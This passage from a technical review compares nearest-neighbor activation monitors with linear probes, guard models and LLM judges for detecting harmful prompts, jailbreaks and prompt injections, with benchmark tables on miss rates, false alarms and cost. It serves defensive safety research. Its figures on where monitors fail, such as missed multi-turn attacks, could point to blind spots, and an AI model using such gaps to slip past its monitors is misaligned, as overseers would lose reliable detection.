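This is a linear probe computed without gradient descent. The covariance can change the classification. For example, if two independent coordinates have variances 4 and 0.25, the harmless mean is (0, 0) and the harmful mean is (2, 1), then the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4, and b is −2.5. An input at (3, 0.2) scores 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.5 = −0.2, so it is slightly more likely to be harmless. By Euclidean distance, it is much closer to the harmful mean because the noisy first coordinate dominates.

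If the two classes have these distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no detector using the same activations can outperform this flat boundary, so a neighbor vote could at best match it, given enough examples. A neighbor vote can outperform a well-fitted probe only where the best boundary isn't flat.

### When the best boundary isn't flat

The best boundary between two Gaussian classes is curved when their covariances differ, because the terms in xᵀΣ⁻¹x no longer cancel. For example, jailbreaks built from a few templates might form a tight group inside a much broader cloud of harmless prompts. Suppose that, in one dimension, both classes have mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for harmful inputs and 3 for harmless ones. The harmful class then has the higher density between −1.57 and 1.57, and the harmless class has the higher density outside it. A linear score has an AUROC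 of 0.5, while a nearest-neighbor monitor can detect the dense group in the middle.

Clusters can cause the same problem. If harmful clusters lie at −3 and 3 and a harmless one lies at 0, no single threshold separates the classes. This is less likely in many dimensions. A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points, however they are labelled, unless they have a special arrangement, such as lying along a line. With 2,560 dimensions, a linear probe could separate 200 compact clusters by class. It would fail only if harmless clusters lay between harmful ones, or if the clusters were wide enough to overlap.

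Jailbreaks seem to differ inside the model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token which attempts would succeed. On familiar methods, accuracy was above 80% for three of five models and at least 70% for the others. When they held out one method at a time, average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance.

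Nonlinear probes also had trouble with new attack methods, so a flexible boundary wasn't enough. A nearest-neighbor monitor would also lack relevant examples of a held-out method. The result is consistent with attacks forming separate clusters, but it gives no reason to expect the monitor to detect a new method.

### Prototypes at several layers

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* tests a method between a single linear probe and a neighbor vote. Its Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) computes one harmful and one harmless prototype at each layer, with a shared covariance. If d₁ and d₀ are the Mahalanobis distances to the harmful and harmless prototypes, and both classes are equally common, the layer's probability of harm is

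P = 1 / (1 + exp(½(d₁² − d₀²)))

The paper's formula has exp(d) where this derivation gives exp(−½d²). As printed, it would give the farther class the higher probability, so builders should use the version above.

MLPM then learns a weight for each layer, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each layer's boundary is flat, but the combined boundary can bend because the layers' probabilities level off near 0 and 1. Once a layer's probability is close to either end, stronger evidence from that layer barely changes the combined score.

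The table gives average F1 scores on eight sets of harmful and harmless prompts. All the methods used training data from one collection, WildGuardMix.

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean distance, several layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
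| Mahalanobis distance, several layers (MLPM) | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |
| Better of two earlier activation-based detectors | 84.5 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 84.4 |

At the last layer, accounting for the covariance raised F1 by 6 to 10 points. Adding more layers then raised it by only another 0.6 to 3.4 points, so most of the benefit came from a better linear boundary.

This also suggests an improvement to nearest-neighbor monitors. kNNGuard's standardization corrects for the variance of each coordinate but not for correlations between coordinates. A builder could correct for both by whitening the activations, which means multiplying each one by Σ^(−1/2), before measuring distances. With only 100 examples, the estimate of Σ would be poor, so whitening needs a test on held-out data.

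MLPM reached competitive F1 scores with about 1,000 training examples and flagged about 1% of benign prompts. A builder can add or remove an example by recalculating an average, which keeps some of the convenience of a reference bank. But five new attacks in a class of 1,000 move the class's prototype only 0.5% of the way toward them. With k = 5, the same five attacks can fill an input's neighbor list, so a nearest-neighbor monitor can react much faster to a new, narrow kind of attack.

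### Tests on the same activations

Few studies compare nearest neighbors and a linear probe on the same activations with similar tuning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison. It mainly tests whether sparse autoencoder features improve probes, but its baselines include both nearest neighbors and logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

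Kantamneni and colleagues compared five methods on last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks with up to 1,024 training examples each. The tasks included detecting toxicity, hate speech and spam, as well as identifying whether an athlete plays basketball. For each method, they tried ten settings and chose the one with the highest validation AUROC. At layer 20, where these methods worked best, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC on more tasks than any other method.

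This is good evidence for starting with a linear probe. But a count of wins doesn't show how much worse the nearest-neighbor method did, and AUROC doesn't measure recall at a low false-positive rate. Kantamneni and colleagues also tuned only the number of neighbors, while kNNGuard and SALLIE combine several layers.

PIShield, the injection detector that flagged nearly every harmless input in SALLIE's tests, also uses logistic regression, but the two detectors didn't use the data in the same way. Azov and colleagues trained PIShield's classifier on the same validation data they used to choose its layer and threshold. A classifier tends to give more extreme scores to its training examples than to new inputs, so a threshold chosen from those scores can easily fail on new inputs. SALLIE had a separate bank of examples and used the validation data only for tuning.

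Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared prototypes with trained probes on 15 models. The prototype method was Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues proposed. At each layer, it takes an input's cosine similarity to the average activation for harmful inputs and subtracts its similarity to the average for harmless inputs. It then averages these differences across layers.

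On familiar kinds of prompts, every activation-based method scored an AUROC of at least 0.998, so that test couldn't distinguish them. Mishra and colleagues therefore used 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong class, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with alarming words. The table gives median results for activations at the end of the user's instruction, with 2,000 training examples per class. Each monitor's threshold let it flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

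| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard, standardized, later layers only | 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |

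The neural network can learn a curved boundary, but its AUROC was no better than the linear probe's. It caught more harmful prompts at the low false-positive rate, so a curved boundary may help there. Text-only sentence embeddings did about as well as activations overall, although the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher on harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments.

With only 100 examples per class, the probe's direction was almost identical to the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine similarity of 0.999. The mathematics of logistic regression offers a likely explanation. Training usually starts with w = 0, where the model gives every example a probability of ½. For n examples per class, the first step changes w in proportion to

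Σ (yᵢ − ½)xᵢ = (n/2)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where yᵢ is 1 for harmful examples and 0 for harmless ones. With few examples, a builder normally needs a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps w close to this direction. So someone with a bank the size of kNNGuard's can get a reasonable linear probe by subtracting two averages. A monitor doesn't need neighbors to avoid training.

Increasing the training data from 100 to 2,000 examples per class helped the probe but barely helped Latent Guard, whose AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.65. At the last token before the reply, more data made the linear probe worse. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model refused, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Latent Guard stayed 7.4 points ahead of the model's refusals. Mishra and colleagues conclude that activations at this position mainly reflect the model's decision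 to refuse, and that training on more harm labels moves the probe away from that signal. A comparison at one token position may therefore not hold at another.

### Probes trained on distances to examples

Another design trains a linear probe on distances to stored examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, call the stored examples anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g, and compute its angle to the corresponding vector gᵢ of each anchor:

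θᵢ = arccos((g · gᵢ) / (‖g‖ ‖gᵢ‖))

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles. The anchored probe learns a weight vᵢ for each angle θᵢ and computes the score Σ vᵢθᵢ + b. It uses the angle to every anchor, whereas a neighbor vote uses the labels of only the closest examples. The anchors don't need labels, though the probe's training examples do.

Bakker and Louizos tested this on text the models had written. For prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, the probes had to predict whether a guard model would call the resulting exchange unsafe. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the probes had to predict after 128 tokens whether the model's solution would be correct. The table gives AUROC averaged over several models. In the last column, the probe came from a different model.

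| Task | Standard probe | Anchored probe | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Replacing thousands of coordinates with 300 to 600 distances therefore reduced performance only slightly on the safety tasks. The gain on MATH may come from using more layers, because the standard probe used only one, at 80% of the network's depth. These results show that distances to examples preserve most of the useful information, but a vote among the nearest few examples may not use it as well as trained weights do.

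### Moving to another model or an updated one

Standard probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, because activations from different models aren't comparable even when they have the same length, as they do here. To move an anchored probe, they ran the same anchors through the new model, measured angles there and kept the old weights, which required no labels from the new model. For the results above, they chose the source probe that worked best on other models they already had labels for.

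Transfer to model families outside the original group was less reliable. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. On BeaverTails, it was 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, but the newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts. A test set of 200 prompts would contain only about two to ten unsafe answers, so these estimates are very uncertain.

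Transfer failed more clearly on MATH, where probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of about 0.52, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. The model's activations contained the information, but the transferred probes didn't detect it. Transfer into weak models also failed. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a probe moved from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a 1-billion-parameter one performed near chance, while transfer from the smaller model to the larger one reached 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. The losses from transfer were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

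Updates to a single model were easier to handle. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on refusal examples without changing the probes. Anchored probes that used all layers kept more of their performance than standard probes or single-layer anchored probes. They were also more robust to quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision.

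For monitors that check prompts, portability is a weak argument for choosing a nearest-neighbor monitor over a probe. A prompt's harm label doesn't depend on the model, so a builder who has the labelled prompts can run them through the new model and either store the activations or train a new probe. Both take one forward pass per prompt, and fitting the probe adds little computation. Anchored transfer is more useful when the labels are unavailable, such as when the data are private, or when they depend on what each model writes. In every case the builder still has to check the threshold, which often transferred badly when Azov and colleagues moved SALLIE between models.

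### The standard set by Gemini's probes

The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini models are a demanding standard for nearest-neighbor monitors. They had to distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary coding questions and legitimate security work. Some attacks were short requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

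A probe that averages its score over all tokens is nearly useless on such prompts, because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights of many irrelevant tokens can still add up. Kramár and colleagues tried two main alternatives. Both first pass the activation of each token j through a small neural network to produce a new vector yⱼ.

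MultiMax uses several learned directions v₁ to v_H, called heads. For each head it keeps only the highest-scoring token, then adds the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Extra harmless text can't dilute this score, but it can raise it, because each added token is another chance of a high value. The rolling-attention probe reduces this risk by taking an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and using the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

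| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% |

Kramár and colleagues trained all but the last probe only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations of every token no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling-attention probe performed nearly as well without that expense, and they selected it for further experiments. It still flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions and missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns.

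The longest input in Ronchetti's kNNGuard audit was less than 1% as long as the average long harmless prompt in the Gemini tests. Ronchetti's window scoring could easily dilute or miss a short request, because it reads only every 256th token. A builder could instead adapt the rolling design by computing a neighbor score at each token, averaging the scores over ten tokens and taking the highest average. This would need reference examples from individual tokens and a threshold calibrated on complete long prompts.

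Production systems also need very low false-positive rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at thresholds that refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. The probes were competitive with fine-tuned language-model classifiers at resisting a fixed set of jailbreaks, but did worse when they used fewer layers. The neighbor-based detector MTK already missed most jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, ten times the WildChat rate, although the two tests used different attacks.

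### Probes trained on a handful of harmful examples

People often recommend nearest neighbors when harmful examples are scarce, because they assume a probe needs many training examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the AI safety group FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes trained on only 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to detect spam emails using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The other was to detect dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure.

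Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes either on equal numbers of positive and negative examples or on the few positives plus many negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For their linear probes, they gave errors on the rare class more weight so that the negatives wouldn't dominate training. Using many negatives improved the five best probes by the following averages:

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% FPR |
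|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

Extra harmless examples help a probe learn which directions vary in ordinary data and deserve little weight, but a nearest-neighbor vote can't use them this way. With three harmful examples and 1,750 harmless ones, a plain majority vote can come out harmful only if k is 5 or less. With k = 5, all three harmful examples must be among the neighbors, and with k = 1, a single example decides the vote. A score that compares distances to each class would work better with this imbalance.

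The benefit didn't clearly carry over to unfamiliar data. On text-message spam, probes with 1 to 10 positives gained 0.012 AUROC from the extra negatives but lost 3.1 points of recall. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write more spam examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, performance fell, particularly for a classifier based on class averages, perhaps because similar synthetic emails pulled the average toward one style.

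The study weakens the claim that scarce data require a nearest-neighbor method, although it doesn't compare probes with nearest-neighbor monitors, and spam is an easy concept for a language model. A builder with five harmful examples and thousands of harmless ones should also test a weighted linear probe.

### A fair test

A fair test would give nearest neighbors and logistic regression the same labelled examples, with training, validation, calibration and test data separated by source and template. Both should use activations from the same tokens and layers, under the same system prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that a task-specific prompt made probes significantly more accurate. Comparing kNNGuard, which uses such a prompt, with a probe that doesn't would therefore partly measure the effect of the prompt.

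The tuning budgets should match too. One reasonable design gives each method 20 settings:

| Choice | Nearest neighbors | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | None, standardization, PCA or whitening | The same four options |
| Main setting | k = 1, 3, 5, 13 or 25 | Five strengths of the penalty on large weights |
| Layers | Scores averaged over nine layers | Scores averaged over the same nine |

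If the monitor is meant to operate at a 1% false-positive rate, validation recall at that rate should decide between the settings. Repeating the test with 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 examples per class, and several random selections at each size, would show whether one method works better with little data. If the comparison includes neural-network probes, each random starting point counts toward the tuning budget. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the best on validation data. This typically lowered their weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, less than the 3.9-point gap between the averaging linear probe and the best design.

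To compare how well the monitor and the probe rank inputs, the tester should set their thresholds so that each flags the same share of the harmless test prompts. Matching their false-positive rates on calibration data isn't enough, because those rates can change on other data. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one probe's threshold blocked 1.8% of its calibration prompts but 26% of harmless prompts from a benchmark. The tester should separately report each method's false-positive and false-negative rates at the thresholds chosen on calibration data, since an operator would have to use those thresholds.

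The test prompts should include matched pairs, unfamiliar sources and long inputs, because both methods may score almost perfectly on familiar data. A text-only classifier trained on the same examples would show whether either method needs activations. A classifier based on class averages would help show whether individual neighbors contribute anything.

Detecting a small difference between the monitor and a probe takes many test prompts. Suppose both are tested on the same 500 attacks, and the probe alone catches 35 while the nearest-neighbor monitor alone catches 25. The probe's recall is two percentage points higher, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the methods were equally good. Setting the threshold also takes many harmless prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, only ten of 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold, so 10,000 would give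 a much more reliable estimate of where to set it.

Finally, the tester should measure how much each method improves when given a few examples of attacks it missed. They could choose a family of attacks that both methods miss, add five examples to the monitor's bank and to the probe's training data, and refit the probe with extra weight on those five. After resetting both thresholds to the same false-positive rate, they should test new attacks from that family and from all the others. Improving from a few examples is the nearest-neighbor monitor's most plausible advantage, but it has to show up as lower error rates rather than time saved, because a probe fitted to a few thousand examples takes very little time to retrain.

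## Comparing the monitor with guard models and language-model judges

Guard models and LLM judges take text as input, so an operator can use them without access to any model's activations. A nearest-neighbor monitor is worth choosing over them only if it makes fewer errors, responds faster or costs less.

### kNNGuard's benchmark

The most favorable evidence comes from Abdelfattah and colleagues' own benchmark of kNNGuard, which covers six domains. In three topical domains (coding instructions, code outputs and medical prompts), kNNGuard had to separate on-topic from off-topic inputs. The other three were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The table compares kNNGuard, which blends activation and embedding scores, with two fine-tuned guard models. Total error is the FPR plus the FNR, so random guessing scores 100%.

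| | kNNGuard | Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 87.4% | 82.7% | 79.2% |
| Total error | 26.3% | 44.2% | 35.9% |
| Time per prompt | 47 ms | 126 ms | 455 ms |

The safety guard's figures cover only the domains relevant to it, so they aren't directly comparable with kNNGuard's.

kNNGuard's average also combines very different results. In the topical domains, its F1 was 99.1%, 99.3% and 95.3%, with FPRs of at most 0.9%. For all six domains to average 87.4%, the other three must average

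(6 × 87.4 − 99.1 − 99.3 − 95.3) / 3 = 76.9%

If half of a test set is harmful, flagging every input gives an F1 of 66.7%, so 76.9% is a modest result.

We can split the total error in a similar way. Precision can't exceed 100%, so an F1 of 95.3% requires a recall of at least 91%. By the same reasoning, the monitor misses at most 1.8% and 1.4% of the inputs it should flag in the two coding domains. With false positives included, the three topical domains contribute at most 15 percentage points of error in total. If the 26.3% is a plain average over six domains, total error on safety, jailbreaks and injections must average between 48% and 53%. A monitor that flags 20% of harmless prompts and misses 30% of harmful ones would have an error in that range.

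That is worse than the safety guard's 35.9%. The results announcement describes the guard's relevant domains only as "safety". If this means all three of the harder domains, the fine-tuned guard was more accurate than kNNGuard on both measures, though about ten times slower. If it means general safety prompts alone, the averages don't show which was better. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for using kNNGuard to keep a coding assistant on topic, but much weaker evidence for using it to detect jailbreaks.

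The research came from Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, so outside tests are especially valuable. In Ronchetti's audit, the blended score had an AUROC of 0.81 with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.75 with Gemma-4-E4B-it on short moderation prompts. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, the false-positive and false-negative rates at the best threshold would add up to about 54% and 64%. Under the same assumption, the monitor would catch about 14% and 8% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR. The audit didn't include guard models, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better on the same prompts.

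### How much guard models vary

A guard model's results depend heavily on its training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained three versions of one guard, one each on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Each version had the highest F1 of the three on a different test, and the gap between the best and worst version was 9 to 15 points. An operator whose traffic resembles none of these datasets could see F1 fall by at least as much. This supports using a monitor that the operator can adapt with local examples.

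A guard's scores also depend on what it was built to detect. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector of jailbreaks and injections, had F1 scores between 9% and 41% on the same tests. It isn't designed to recognize harmful requests in general, so these low scores don't mean it is bad at detecting jailbreaks and injections. Scoring a guard only on relevant domains is therefore reasonable, even though it makes averages hard to compare.

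Smaller guards can be nearly as accurate as large ones. *DT-Guard* (2026) reports an average F1 on prompts of 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and 0.825 for the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard reached 0.886. These scores come from different tests than kNNGuard's, but they suggest that an operator who needs speed should also try a guard with under a billion parameters, because comparing kNNGuard only with full-sized guards would overstate its advantage.

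### SALLIE and two commercial judges

Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with two inexpensive commercial models from 2025, used as judges. They instructed each judge to look for injections and jailbreaks and to avoid flagging legitimate requests. The judge could also read the application's system prompt, if it had one. The judges got no labelled examples, and they answered yes or no, so there was no threshold to tune.

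| | GPT-4.1-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | SALLIE with Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Text jailbreaks missed | 7% | 4% | 39% | 20% |
| Text injections missed | 1% | 8% | 32% | 25% |
| Image jailbreaks missed | 33% | 38% | 0% | 24% |
| Image injections missed | 23% | 75% | 0% | 32% |
| Harmless text flagged | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 6% |
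| Harmless images flagged | 0.2% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Both judges were clearly better than SALLIE on text. GPT-4.1-Mini missed about 3% of all text attacks, compared with 34% for SALLIE on Phi-3.5, and neither judge raised a false alarm. SALLIE's result is poor for a method with 65,000 labelled examples, since the judges needed only a page of instructions.

On images, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught all 646 attacks, while GPT-4.1-Mini missed about 26%. SALLIE's higher false-alarm rate doesn't fully explain the gap, since with only its threshold recalibrated, it still caught 97.5% with no false alarms. But the advantage depends on which model's activations SALLIE uses. On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed more image injections than GPT-4.1-Mini.

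An operator could therefore use a judge for text and an activation monitor for images. Newer judges may handle images better, so the comparison is worth repeating before building a bank for images.

### Why F1 can mislead

A detector can have a high F1 and still have a false-alarm rate that no operator would accept. SALLIE's test set has 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.75. PIShield flagged nearly every harmless input but missed some attacks, and its F1 was 0.70.

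KCD, the nearest-neighbor detector that subtracts the distance to one class from the distance to the other, has the same problem. On Phi-3.5, it had a higher F1 than SALLIE (0.91 against 0.87). But KCD flagged an average of 32% of harmless texts over three training runs, while SALLIE flagged 0.5%. Most operators would prefer SALLIE's false-alarm rate, even though SALLIE missed many more textual injections.

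Rare attacks can even reverse a ranking by F1. On the test images, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 had an F1 of 0.96 and GPT-4.1-Mini had 0.85. Now suppose that only one image in 1,000 is an attack and the error rates stay the same:

| | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | 100% | 10.7% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 74% | 0.2% | 25% | 0.38 |

The judge's FPR is based on a single false alarm in 460 images, so the judge's precision is very uncertain. SALLIE's precision would be below 1% regardless.

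Averaging F1 over several datasets has a related problem, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts in each. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses the equally weighted average F1 over three datasets as its headline score. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, one of the three, are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% FPR on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also publishes each guard's recall and the share of safe content it allows, which are more useful for choosing a guard.

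As with probes, comparing the monitor's recall with a guard's is fair only when their false-positive rates match. Many guards and judges return only a verdict, so the monitor's threshold usually has to be adjusted to match their rate.

### Reading the prompt or the answer

Guard models can check a prompt before the main model runs, or its answer afterwards. A monitor that reads only the prompt can't determine what the model will write. If the model samples its words at random, the same prompt can produce identical activations but lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

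The protection a given recall provides depends on which harmful prompts the monitor catches. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the model would refuse 900 and answer 100. A monitor might catch 880 of the prompts the model would refuse but only 20 of those it would answer. Its recall would be 90%, but it would reduce the number of harmful answers only from 100 to 80. A builder should therefore measure recall separately on prompts that the model answers.

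A prompt monitor also can't detect a harmful answer to a harmless request. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a media agent that receives an ordinary prompt and produces an inappropriate image. An assistant might also include another customer's data in a reply to a routine question. An output guard can catch these cases, and some guards can check both the prompt and the answer in one call.

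Checking the answer can also reduce needless refusals, because an input guard would block an alarming prompt even if the model's reply were safe. *Safe responses matter* (2026) proposes OutGuard to address this problem in models that accept images. OutGuard trains a classifier on the activations at each layer and keeps the classifiers that do well on validation data. It releases the answer if more than half of them classify it as safe. OutGuard shows that an activation monitor can work on outputs, although it uses trained classifiers instead of stored neighbors.

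Guard models have a better record on responses than nearest-neighbor monitors. *DT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 0.863 on responses for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, about the same as on prompts. kNNGuard and SALLIE have no comparable results.

If a guard needs the complete answer, the operator has to delay the text until the check is finished or let users read it unchecked. *NExT-Guard*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that guards trained on complete answers already contain risk signals for individual tokens. It uses these signals to check text as it streams, without labels for each token.

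### Computing time

A monitor's computation has two main parts, the forward pass that produces the activations and the search for neighbors. The search takes little computation when the bank is small. kNNGuard's search takes about 2.3 million multiplications, while a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 2 trillion to read a 500-token prompt, nearly a million times as many. Almost all of kNNGuard's 47 milliseconds must therefore go to running the language model and the sentence encoder.

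A large bank can make the search slower than the forward pass. Azov and colleagues timed SALLIE on GPUs, with the neighbor search on a CPU. The table gives milliseconds per input, using a 1,000-token input for the forward pass. It excludes the time to encode an image and to move data between processors.

| Model | Forward pass | Search, text | Search, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 174 | 43 | 1,024 |
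| Phi-3.5 | 292 | 420 | 1,743 |
| SmolVLM2 | 216 | 44 | 322 |

The image searches are slow because they use uncompressed vectors. The recalibrated Phi-3.5 version that caught 97.5% of image attacks compresses its vectors to 512 entries, as the text version does, so its search should take closer to 420 milliseconds than 1,743. An approximate search index, which finds most of the nearest examples without checking every example, would reduce the time further.

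If the monitor uses activations the monitored model already computes, the only extra computation is the search. kNNGuard normally can't reuse those activations because its classifying instructions come before the user's text and change the text's activations. Instructions placed after the text would leave them unchanged, so the model could process the text once, keep the results for its answer, and process the extra instructions separately.

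In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used this design for a probe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They appended a request to decide whether the input contained harmful biological information, then read the activation at the end. They estimate that this adds about 3% to the main model's computation. A nearest-neighbor monitor could use the same activations, but nobody has published a test of this with kNNGuard.

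The same trick can reduce the compute a judge needs. Cunningham and colleagues also appended the instructions to the main model's input and measured the probability it gave to the answer "harmful". Many guards generate a written verdict token by token, but this method doesn't need one. Part of kNNGuard's speed advantage may therefore come from skipping generation, which a guard or judge can do too.

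### Storage and updates

Even SALLIE's uncompressed image bank for Gemma-3 takes less space than an 8-billion-parameter guard model. These are approximate sizes:

| Detector | Storage |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 10 kB |
| kNNGuard's activation bank | 9 MB |
| SALLIE's image bank, 64 entries per vector | 0.3 GB |
| SALLIE's image bank, uncompressed | 11 GB |
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters at 16 bits | 16 GB |

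An operator can keep a bank in ordinary memory, while a guard model normally occupies more expensive accelerator memory. But if the monitor uses a separate language model as its encoder, the operator has to store that model too.

Updating a small bank is fast, since kNNGuard's takes about 8 seconds to build. Even building a bank of 13,854 prompts was about 60 times faster than fine-tuning. Editing an LLM judge's instructions takes even less work. For all three methods, testing the new version will usually take longer than making it.

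### Sending some inputs to a larger model

An operator can run a cheap monitor on every input and a more accurate model on only a few, an arrangement called a cascade. If C₁ is the cost of the cheap check, C₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of harmless inputs that reach the second check, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

The formula leaves out harmful inputs because they are rare. Suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, and a judge as large as the main model uses 100%. If 5% of harmless inputs reach the judge, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%, about a twentieth of the compute needed to judge every input.

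Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades for requests about biological weapons. They trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on new kinds of disguise and on successful attacks by human red-teamers. Their measure of accuracy covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, where a deployed monitor would have to work. They estimated costs for illustration, because the real ones would reveal details of the models:

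| Detector | Extra computation, relative to the main model |
|---|---|
| Probe, highest moving average over tokens | 0.1% |
| Separate small classifier | 2% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% |
| Separate large classifier | 25% |

Used alone, the probe performed slightly better than the 2% classifier, and the model with one retrained layer performed about as well as the 25% classifier. Using either one as the first stage of a cascade, followed by a fully trained classifier as large as the main model, cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

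Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different errors, so the first stage removes more false alarms than real attacks. However, the second stage never receives an attack that the first stage clears. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. The first stage's threshold therefore needs to be low enough to miss very few attacks, and lower than it would be for a monitor that blocks requests itself.

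Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two thresholds for requests about cyberattacks. Their cascade clears inputs with a low probe score, flags those with a high one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had complementary weaknesses:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
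| Attacks over several turns missed | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.6% | 2.0% |

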